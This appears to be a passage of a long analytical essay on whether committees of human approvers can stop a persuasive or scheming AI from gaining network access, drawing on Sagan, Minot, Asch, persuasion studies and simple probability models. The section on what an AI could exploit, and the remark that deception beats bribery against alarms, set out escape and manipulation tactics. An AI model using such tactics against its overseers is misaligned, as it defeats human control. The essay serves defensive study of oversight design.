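### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google has already had to deal with an employee whom conversations with an AI had convinced that it was sentient. In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI organization, began testing a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. He also talked to it about religion, rights and its supposed fear of being switched off. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document entitled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included a transcript of the model's answers.

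Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, looked into the claim and rejected it. Google said its ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence that it wasn't. Lemoine then went outside the company. *The Washington Post*, which broke the story that June, reported that he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee.

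Google placed him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of about 200 colleagues, asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. Nobody replied, according to the *Post*. Google dismissed him in July.

Several of the protections described above applied here. Lemoine couldn't grant LaMDA anything important by himself, so he had to convince people who had not been part of his conversations, and do much of it in writing. They had different expertise and interests, and the company relieved him of his duties during the dispute. The reviewers probably weren't immune to the impression that had moved him. Agüera y Arcas wrote in a June 2022 essay in *The Economist*, published a few days before the *Post*'s story, that he had felt the ground shift under his feet when he talked to models of this kind. He still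 rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient.

But LaMDA was not trying to escape or do anything else that would test an institution. Lemoine chose the subjects and led the conversations. He said the model mainly wanted engineers to ask its consent before they experimented on it, which is a much smaller request than release. It didn't choose him as a target, adapt its case for the executives or offer them anything. The episode is therefore some evidence that one employee's sincere conviction doesn't easily spread through a company, but hardly any evidence about how the company would fare against an AI that was working to spread it.

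Google also had good reasons to say no whatever the transcript contained, because a sentient product would have caused it serious legal and commercial problems. If a model had convinced an engineer that it was ready for a profitable launch, the executives might have been much easier to persuade. The company easily set aside one worried employee, and it could do the same to an employee who is right to warn his colleagues that a model is manipulating them.

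## The view that institutions have weaknesses no lone guard has

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that this could leave the sites less secure. He was objecting to reasoning that works well for machines. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, a car with two independent circuits loses its brakes only one time in a hundred. Guards aren't independent in this way, because they know about each other, and adding one can change how the others work.

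Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards can backfire, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his explanation. He wrote about people who guard buildings, but each reason has a counterpart for people who approve an AI's requests.

### How extra guards can backfire

An extra guard can bring down the whole defence. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines. Each added engine makes it more likely that at least one will keep the plane in the air, but it could also catch fire and destroy the rest. Boeing weighed these effects for the 777 and decided that two engines were safer than three or more.

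Adding guards can add risk, because any of them may turn out to be a traitor. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe how Indian officials posted extra security staff at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984, after death threats against her and her family. The officer in charge later said that they had been thinking about an attack from outside. That October, two of her own bodyguards, one a longtime favourite and the other a recent addition, killed her.

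Whether this carries over to AI depends on what the extra person can do alone. A bodyguard can shoot without anyone's permission. A fourth approver at the software company would be one more person the AI had to win over, but another administrator with the network password would give it a new way to escape. A growing oversight department will probably hire both kinds of people.

Social shirking means checking less carefully because others are also checking. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers, though a fault that is hard to see could also survive 100 careful reviews. *How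 a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) connects shirking with a related effect from social psychology, in which people who are unsure whether something is wrong relax when they see that nobody else seems worried. An approver might do the same on finding two signatures already on a request.

Sagan's remaining reason is that people take bigger risks when they trust a safeguard. He applies it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its boosters. The joint had two rubber seals, the second meant to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which was responsible for the boosters, worried that cold weather would affect the seals. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. At launch, the cold caused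 both seals to fail.

Other explanations of the launch decision put more weight on NASA's schedule, or on procedures that had gradually led staff to accept the risk. These could all be partly right. At the software company, a manager who would never give a model broad network access on one engineer's word might grant it because three approvers and an auditor back the decision.

Sagan showed that these effects can outweigh the benefit of extra guards, but not that they usually do. In his numerical example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the formula. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness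 peaks higher than in Sagan's example and later declines without collapsing. If the multiplier is 0.95, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective. Bunn found no public data on the true numbers, but he thought a collapse at six guards was implausible because many sites have large guard forces.

He also pointed out that a very small force can't staff a two-person rule, so some of the protections that make an institution hard to subvert require extra people. But he added to Sagan's worries by noting that an organization that expands quickly may overwork its staff, shorten their training and cut corners on background checks.

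Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-cause failures, in the form of infiltrators, reduced security as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the damage worse. Taking greater risks left the system vulnerable to common-cause failures but didn't make it backfire by itself. Likewise, the managers' trust in the second seal mattered only because the cold could make both seals fail. A simulation can't show how real guards behave, and this one assumes that infiltration becomes more likely when a force outgrows the organization's ability to supervise it.

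### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone involved knowing they were on board. The crew was supposed to be carrying twelve cruise missiles with no warheads, six on a pylon under each wing, but the missiles on one pylon still had theirs.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The squadron that maintained the missiles decided to prepare a different pylon from the one scheduled, because the new choice had parts closer to their expiry dates. The staff's day-to-day documents still listed the original pylon, so a team went to fetch that one, which nobody had prepared.

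Four groups were supposed to verify the payload before take-off: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles away, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None did so properly. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* reconstructed the morning from more than 70 interviews. The team in the storage building should have shone a flashlight into a small window on every missile and read the label inside. The investigation board estimated that this check should take about 45 minutes. The building held five loaded pylons, and one left only 22 minutes after the building was opened.

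The tow drivers hitched up their trailers without verifying the payloads. A controller authorized the move without consulting tracking software that would have shown him the warheads, and his supervisor admitted never having trained controllers to use it for this purpose. The crew that attached the pylons to the bomber was not required to check inside the missiles. The next morning the radar navigator, who was required to check all twelve, looked at only one missile on the harmless side.

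A maintenance chief also raised a warning while the team was still at the storage buildings. She telephoned the deputy head of the handling section to say that the pylon had never been through her shop, and he promised to get back to her. The first schedule he opened didn't list the pylon, but a colleague told him he was looking at the wrong one. Another schedule and some notes on an office whiteboard did list it, so he let the move go ahead. The notes came from a meeting that used the mistaken slides, so he had checked her warning against records that repeated the error. Raaberg had no doubt that the maintenance chief would have stopped the operation if the deputy had called her back.

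Minot is strong evidence that many checks can fail together in an organization with every reason to be careful, but weaker evidence that having many checks caused the failure. It does look like a textbook case of shirking. Raaberg wrote that the squadron's staff "all assumed the other was doing their job", and he summed up the supervisors' failure as too much trust and no verification. But the inquiries also found causes that could have affected someone working alone. To save time, crews had begun hitching up trailers before the first check was finished, which is what Norman would expect of dedicated workers whose safeguards slow them down. Some staff thought that "verify" didn't mean looking. Missile handlers had once signed for each weapon by serial number at every handover, but the Air Force had dropped that requirement for bomber weapons. Everyone also wrongly believed that the missiles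 were harmless.

A crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the proper procedure and looking, as the crews at Minot should have done. That one check was enough to catch an error that several other groups had missed, although by then the bomber had crossed the country.

Outside supervision had not caught the decline in working practices. Minot's bomber wing had gone through twelve major inspections since 1996, but Raaberg found no clear sign in the reports that it had become lax. The Defense Science Board concluded that inspectors had missed changes that compromised the procedures. A company that audits its oversight of an AI once a year could make the same mistake, because each shortcut might look minor and the written rules would still be in place.

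Nobody at Minot was trying to deceive anyone. But one wrong entry in a working document reached nearly every crew, so an adversary who wanted the same outcome would not have needed a separate lie for each. The maintenance chief was the exception because she knew from her own work that the pylon had not been there.

### Why a group might be easier to persuade

The LessWrong reader who asked for evidence that groups resist persuasion also listed reasons why extra guards might help an AI. If the organization would have picked its most competent person as the lone gatekeeper, every additional guard lowers the average competence. The AI can start with the weakest member and then use that person to pressure the others, or even attack them. It might be better at group politics than at persuading a lone guard, and a guard who can resist a computer might give in to a colleague. The AI could also start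 an argument that distracts most of the staff, or find a gap that exists only because the arrangement has become so complicated.

The fall in average competence matters less than it seems if the decision must be unanimous, because the AI still needs the most competent member's consent. It matters much more under majority voting, or where any one person can open the connection. A weak member can also do damage without casting the decisive vote, by passing on a false report or wearing down the others.

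Both precautions that the defender of groups relied on, vetting people and relieving those who waver, have failed in serious organizations. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and that many employees who stole from guarded sites became criminals only after they were hired. Vetting also doesn't stop people from giving in to threats. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers to make them open a vault that required both of them, and took £26 million.

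An institution can relieve people only if somebody acts on the warning signs. Before US Army Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had spent years openly defending suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors. Removing him would have been slow and difficult, and the Army was short of officers at his level and wanted to keep a psychiatrist. All his formal evaluations were positive. The more detailed files stayed at each local post, which destroyed them when he moved on. An AI company that wanted to relieve a persuaded approver would at least need an easy way to remove people and records that follow them from one team to the next.

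Separate channels are a better defense against the persuaded colleague. The company can have each approver read the request and record a decision before hearing what the others think. An approver who has given in can then cast one vote but can't lobby the others before they decide. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common external cause. Separating the approvers protects against induced failures, but not against a common cause such as a false form that they all read.

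Separating colleagues also stops a sceptic from warning the others, and at Minot the person with the right information was already too far from the people who needed it. The company could collect independent decisions first and then allow discussion, with a rule that discussion can turn a yes into a no but never a no into a yes.

Keeping the connection closed until the approvers have finished arguing is a simple remedy for the staged argument. Complexity has no equally simple remedy, because every additional rule needs someone to apply it and someone to decide on exceptions. The reader expected an arms race in which the AI might find a hole in each new precaution. A lone gatekeeper with one switch leaves fewer such holes, even if she is much easier to persuade.

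### Overseers who depend on the overseen

In Laffont and Martimort's model, a regulator discovers something and sells her silence. Capture can also happen when nobody has lied to the overseer or offered her anything, because someone who depends on the party she oversees for information, income or success at work may come to share its views.

At the software company, the safety researcher learns what the model's requests mean mainly from the engineers who use it and from the model's own explanations. The security officer's salary comes partly from products the model helped build. The engineer earns her promotion by finishing projects on which the model did most of the work. All of them may still read every request honestly. But a refusal causes them problems the same week, whereas the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Over time they may start to look for a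 good enough reason to refuse a request instead of a good enough reason to approve it.

The Army's treatment of Hasan suggests how strong this pressure can be. He had done little to hide his views, but his superiors were short of staff, and acting on what they knew would have made the shortage worse. An AI that does the work of a whole department would be far harder to give up than one psychiatrist.

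Members of an institution can become attached to an AI, as a lone gatekeeper can, but an institution can also be captured without any of its members changing their minds. If managers promote people who work smoothly with the AI, and sceptics get tired and leave, the company may be run a few years later by people who always trusted the AI.

People captured in this way would have approved even with all the facts, so this isn't subversion in the earlier sense. The usual remedies are to pay overseers from another source, rotate them between posts and reward them for finding faults. Each helps with a different kind of dependence, but dependence on information is probably the hardest to remove, because the people who understand a model best are generally those who work with it every day.

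### Losing checks with nobody manipulated

A captured overseer can still refuse, and might do so in an extreme case, but an organization can remove the person who had the power to refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to do it. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people sometimes refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

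Nobody designed most of these checks. No rule makes a payroll clerk part of the defence against a coup, but plotters who need her help must either persuade her or hide the plot from her. The software company has similar people, such as the technician who connects the cable and might wonder why. If the company automates the technician's job to save money, the three approvers still sign and the auditor still reads the log, but one fewer person could ask an awkward question. If it then replaces two of the approvers with copies of the same model, the form will still show three approvals, but a single fault in the model could produce two of them.

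Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such people would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. They would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use other humans to keep it under control. The conspirators would have removed the institution that oversees the AI, perhaps without any prompting from the AI.

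*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental AI development, without anyone plotting it, a single breakthrough or an openly hostile AI. These systems have served people tolerably well in part because they couldn't run without human workers, consumers and citizens. Each firm or agency that replaces some of these people with AI has an ordinary reason, such as cost or a competitor that has already done it. Together, these replacements mean the systems no longer have to respond to what people want.

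*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because a society with failing institutions might struggle to keep funding and supplying AI research. The argument about one company's oversight needs only the much weaker assumption that the company keeps finding that the latest model does some overseer's job more cheaply. This can continue while the rest of society works well.

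### A committee in a race

Even an institution that has kept its human staff and knows of a danger may fail to act. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a fictional example. A company called OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that its most capable model, Agent-4, is deceiving it. A committee of government officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese competitor is close behind.

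The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to carry on (by six to four, according to Knowt's study notes *AI 2027*), Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other, according to the later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

The scenario was meant to be predictively accurate, but its committee vote is invented, so it isn't evidence of how real committees behave. Its hypothesis is that a group can receive the right warning, discuss it openly and still continue, because its members disagree about what the evidence means and fear what a rival will do while they investigate. If this is right, a deceptive AI needs only to keep the evidence ambiguous, not to convince the committee that it is safe, because competition with the rival will push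 the committee to continue.

The Challenger disaster gives the hypothesis some support. The engineers who warned about the cold lacked the data to prove their case, and the key managers voted unanimously to launch. In both the real and fictional cases, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to stop. A lone gatekeeper would feel the same pressure from a rival, but she couldn't tell herself that five colleagues had voted the same way.

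The missile crews' rules put the burden on those who want to proceed, and under a similar rule OpenBrain's four dissenters would have been more than enough to force a pause. A company that easily adopts such a rule in a quiet year will find it hard to keep once a pause might let a competitor overtake it, and the executives who want to continue may have the power to change it. The pressure could also be worse than in the original story, because the 2026 scenario gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

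### What an AI could exploit on purpose

A scheming AI could exploit several of these weaknesses. It could place one false claim where every approver will read it, concentrate on the member most likely to give in, or start a dispute that distracts the other members. It could encourage capture by making itself indispensable to the people who check it, and a very capable one might recommend cutting the jobs of those who ask awkward questions. Each of these tactics would, at least in principle, leave evidence for an investigator, such as a false statement in the log or a pattern in the model's advice.

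Shirking, taking bigger risks behind a safeguard, and racing a rival need no intent on the AI's part, and capture and the replacement of staff can also happen without it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents together. An AI with bad aims could still benefit, and might only need to be useful and wait. For example, approvers will probably read its requests faster after a year of reasonable ones.

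Waiting is very hard to detect because an AI with good aims would leave the same record. Nobody would raise an alarm either, because the AI hasn't tried to manipulate anyone. The company would have to monitor its own staff instead. It could measure how long approvals take, since a 45-minute check that finishes in 22 minutes is a warning sign whatever the AI is doing. It could also submit false requests that a careful approver should refuse.

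Bunn recommended something similar for nuclear sites, where mock attackers already test the guards. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guard forces were unlikely to take seriously the idea that shirking hurt their own performance. The guards also know when an exercise is under way, so they will probably be more alert than usual. A company that tests its approvers can avoid this problem more easily, because a false request can look exactly like a real one.

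## How much each further approver adds

The software company could measure how often its approvers fail by planting enough false requests. Suppose it finds that each approver consents to one bad request in five. That figure is invented, like the others in the calculations below, and the rate at a real company could be very different. The calculations still show which features of an arrangement change the AI's chances a lot and which hardly matter. Here, an approver "yields" whenever she consents to something she should have refused, whether because of an argument, a lie or a bribe.

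### Everyone's consent or anyone's

A lone gatekeeper who yields with probability 0.2 opens the connection on one attempt in five. If all three approvers must consent and they fail independently, the AI succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 attempts. Each further approver cuts the AI's chance of success to a fifth of what it was.

Suppose that five employees each hold a password that opens the connection, and the AI can try all of them. It fails only if all five refuse, which happens with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. It therefore succeeds with probability 0.67, and a sixth password holder would raise that probability. If the company instead required all five to consent, the AI would succeed with probability 0.0003. For the same five people, the rule about whose consent counts changes the AI's chance by a factor of about 2,000. Adding staff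 helps only if the company requires their joint consent.

If the company keeps its three approvers but two administrators also hold the password and are as likely to yield as the approvers, the AI's chance of success is about 0.37, and almost all of it comes from the administrators. Adding a fourth approver would barely lower that chance, whereas taking the password away from one administrator would lower it to 0.21.

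Majority voting falls in between. If two of three approvers are enough, the AI succeeds with probability 0.10, half its chance against a lone guard. But if each person yields with probability 0.6, a majority yields with probability 0.65, so the committee is slightly worse than one guard. Requiring unanimity never has this problem, but it blocks more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses one good request in ten, three of them block 27%. A company frustrated by this will be tempted to relax the rule.

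### Errors that the approvers share

The figure of 0.008 assumes that the approvers fail independently, which there is good reason to doubt. The simplest way to model shared errors is to suppose that in 10% of cases all three rely on the same source, such as the engineer's summary, and either all are fooled or none are. In those cases, three approvers protect no better than one, and the AI succeeds with probability 0.2. In the other 90%, they fail independently and it succeeds with probability 0.008. The AI's overall probability of success is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.027, more than three times the independent figure.

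Nearly three quarters of that risk comes from the one case in ten where the approvers share a source. Further approvers barely affect that part. A fourth brings the total down to 0.021, and adding more can't bring it below 0.02. If the company instead kept three approvers and halved how often they rely on the same source, the total would be 0.018.

In this model, the approvers are either completely dependent or completely independent. A beta-binomial model allows for partial dependence. Some requests are more convincing than others, so the probability of yielding varies from request to request around an average of 0.2. The approvers decide separately, but their decisions are correlated because they all face the same request. The probability of yielding follows a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β),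 and the correlation between any two approvers' decisions is 1/(α + β + 1).

An average of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.3 require α to be about 0.47 and β about 1.87. The probability that all three yield is then

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × (α + 2)/(α + β + 2) = 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.57 = 0.050.

The first approver yields with probability 0.20. If she does, the request is probably one of the more convincing ones, so the second approver's probability of yielding rises to 0.44. If he yields too, the third's is 0.57. These probabilities rise without anyone applying pressure, even if the approvers have never met.

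Adding approvers keeps lowering the AI's chance of success in this model, but slowly. The chance falls to 0.023 with five approvers and 0.007 with ten, so ten correlated approvers protect about as well as three independent ones. When any one of five password holders can open the connection alone, correlation instead reduces the AI's chance, from 0.67 to 0.48, because the holders who might yield tend to do so on the same requests.

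The correlation of 0.3 is invented, like everything else here. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have a similar difficulty. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) sorts the influence of one action on the next into five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, with an equation for each. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out to revise these equations from experiments. AI oversight doesn't yet have even a rough scale like this.

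Extra approvers may also make each person less careful, as Sagan argued about guards, but the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of joint consent. If a single approver yields with probability 0.2, each of three independent approvers would have to yield with probability 0.58, almost three times as often, for the group to be no better. If the three approvers' decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the break-even probability is about 0.46.

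### Repeated attempts and alarms

The analysis so far assumes that the AI makes only one attempt. If it can keep trying forever and nothing happens when it fails, it will eventually succeed against any arrangement it has some chance of beating, and extra approvers will only delay it. Alarms prevent this by triggering a response to failed attempts.

Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign because somebody raises an alarm and the company acts on it. If an attempt fails without ending the campaign, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d), the AI is back where it started. Its probability of eventual success, E, therefore satisfies E = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)E, which gives E = s/(s + (1 − s)d).

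| Arrangement | One attempt | Eventually, if d = 0.1 | Eventually, if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can grant access | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| One guard | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Three approvers, correlation 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Three approvers, shared source in 10% of cases | 0.027 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Three independent approvers | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Giving a lone guard an alarm that works half the time lowers the risk about as much as adding two correlated colleagues when alarms are rare (0.33 against 0.35). The two measures also strengthen each other, and having both would lower the risk to 0.10.

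The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, that the AI can make as many attempts as it likes, and that an effective alarm stops it for good. A real AI might learn from each refusal what to change, which would raise s over time. Staff who have just refused something odd might be more careful with the next request, which would lower s. Some approvers might never yield, no matter what the AI tried or how often.

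The formula also uses the same d for one guard and three approvers. Adding approvers could lead to more alarms. If each independent approver who refuses has a 10% chance of raising one, the AI's eventual chance of success falls from 0.07 to about 0.03. But social shirking could reduce the number of alarms. If it lowers d from 0.1 to 0.02 with three correlated approvers, the AI's eventual chance is 0.73, slightly higher than with a single guard who reports one failure in ten. Shirking seems more dangerous in reporting than in approving, because an approver who leaves the thinking to others must still sign, while nobody notices a missing report.

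The value of d also depends on the AI's method. A refused bribe is obviously suspicious and will often end the campaign, but a wrong technical claim in a refused request looks like an ordinary mistake, and the engineer may ask the model to correct the form and send it again. An AI that understood this would prefer deception to bribery even if a single bribe were more likely to work.

### How well AI persuades one person

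Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI tries to get a request through a chain of approvers. The experiments below measure only parts of this, such as how well an AI persuades one person and how a group behaves when an AI supplies some of its information or members.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

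The researchers compared AI models with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. To help the human side, they let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to do research, and offered the top performers up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament's best, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary workers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

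In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Conversations with the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

An AI's persuasive advantage over human fraudsters grows with the number of people who must consent. If an AI is twice as likely as a human fraudster to win over each of three independent approvers, it is eight times as likely to win over all three. Adding approvers still makes the AI's task harder, but a company that judged its procedure by how often human fraudsters defeat it would underestimate the AI by more than it would with a single approver.

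The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it did exactly as well as debaters who had practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

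This is encouraging for a company whose approvers read a one-page form, because the form removes the AI's main advantage. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a short form can still contain a lie. If approvers can't judge the accuracy of 12 claims by reading them, they probably can't judge three that way either, although they would have more time to check each one.

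The participants were also very different from trained staff with the authority to refuse. They were paid volunteers in an online study, and nobody would have blamed them for changing their minds about a policy or giving away 50 pence. An approver has to apply rules and could lose her job. She also knows she is dealing with an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Expertise may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

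Training the targets is more promising than training the human persuaders was. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people role-play the training of a language model. Participants then faced AI persuaders in three scenarios, including one in which the AI tried to get them to give it money. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than a control group's. If training had the same effect on the company's approvers, each would yield with probability 0.13 instead of 0.2. For three correlated approvers, the chance that all yield would fall by about half, from 0.050 to 0.026. It is unclear whether the training would work as well against a persuader with months to prepare.

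Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is only weak evidence for a delay before release, because no company would wait five months for each request and the study didn't measure the effect after a day or a week. It also didn't test whether further conversations would have kept the effect alive.

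### What colleagues do to one another

Approvers may also sway one another when they know each other's decisions. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among several others and asked the group to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were his accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group followed it on 36.8% of those 12 rounds, while people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

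The effect hardly depended on the size of the group once there were three accomplices. Students made errors on 3.6% of rounds with one accomplice giving wrong answers, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and even 15 accomplices caused no more errors than three. But when one other person gave correct answers, the student's errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter was an accomplice whose answer was more wrong than the majority's.

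These rates allow a rough estimate for the approval chain. Suppose that each approver has the usual 0.2 chance of yielding on her own, and that one who would have refused signs anyway 3.6% of the time after one signature and 13.6% after two. The probability that all three sign then rises from 0.008 to 0.014, a noticeable increase but a smaller one than if the approvers shared a source in one case out of ten. Pressure would probably be stronger on a technical request than on lines that anyone could compare by eye, but the estimate still suggests that giving approvers separate sources of information matters more than keeping them from seeing each other's signatures.

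Under a unanimity rule, one dissenter is enough to block a request, but she has to hold out, possibly for days, against colleagues who want to get on with their work. This puts her in the position of Asch's student, and a second sceptic could make a big difference to her. Asch also found that losing an ally who changed sides left the student about as exposed as never having had one, while losing an ally who left the room did less harm. An AI that had to overcome a pair of sceptics would therefore gain more by converting one than by getting one moved to another job.

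*Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers given under pressure in Asch's experiments were independent, and Asch himself reported that about a quarter of the students never followed the group. These results are sometimes cited as proof that groups make individuals give in, which is too strong. Many of the replications used American students, according to *The power of social influence*. Conformity also depends on who the colleagues are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version in which people conformed 58% of the time to members of their own group and 8% to outsiders. This modestly supports drawing approvers from departments that don't think of themselves as one team.

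A more ordinary problem with discussion is that people don't tell each other what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with one right answer. Each member had some facts that everyone shared and some that nobody else had, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. In groups left to themselves, all three members voted for the right candidate only 32.6% of the time, even though nobody was lying to them and they would earn a bonus for getting it right.

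This is a concern for anyone who relies on approvers with different expertise. The security officer, the network specialist and the safety researcher may between them know enough to expose a false request and still approve it, because each notices only a small oddity and doesn't mention it. The calculations above treat an approver's knowledge as affecting only her own decision. If three people must combine what they know to catch a lie, each can do her own job well and all three can still approve the request.

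A language model that summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement raised the success rate to 56.5%, although it didn't know the right answer. A company might reasonably want such a helper for its approvers. However, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that a helper can change what a group decides without anybody intending it. The study's 879 participants, also in groups of three, divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so much. But with one facilitator, groups gave 5.5 percentage points less to a women's charity than groups without a facilitator.

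The transcripts suggest that the AI did this by restating members' proposals, which made some unusual ones look more official. Participants preferred having the facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, even though it didn't make participation more equal. The analysis of steering was exploratory, and moving a donation by 5.5 points is much less than getting consent to something forbidden. But this AI was only trying to help. One that wanted a particular decision could presumably steer the group more in the same role, and the members' level of agreement wouldn't reveal the steering. In the shared-source model, a facilitator like this counts as another document that all three approvers rely on.

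### When some of the approvers are AIs

AI reviewers are cheap and can read every log, which might help an organization avoid the weaknesses of human reviewers, but their errors are highly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. It calculates that the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, by dividing nine by 1 + 8 × 0.39. By the same formula, three approvers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.9. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one question in the whole set.

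*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones. It also found that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. A company that buys reviewers from several suppliers should therefore expect some benefit, but much less than the number of reviewers suggests.

These judges didn't see each other's answers. When AIs do, they can be swayed by something like the group pressure Asch studied. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one AI decide after reading the opinions of five others, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such advisers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. Longer arguments also did more damage, much as volume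 sways people. Most of the models were small or dated by 2026, but Ko and colleagues report a similar weakness in a reasoning model.

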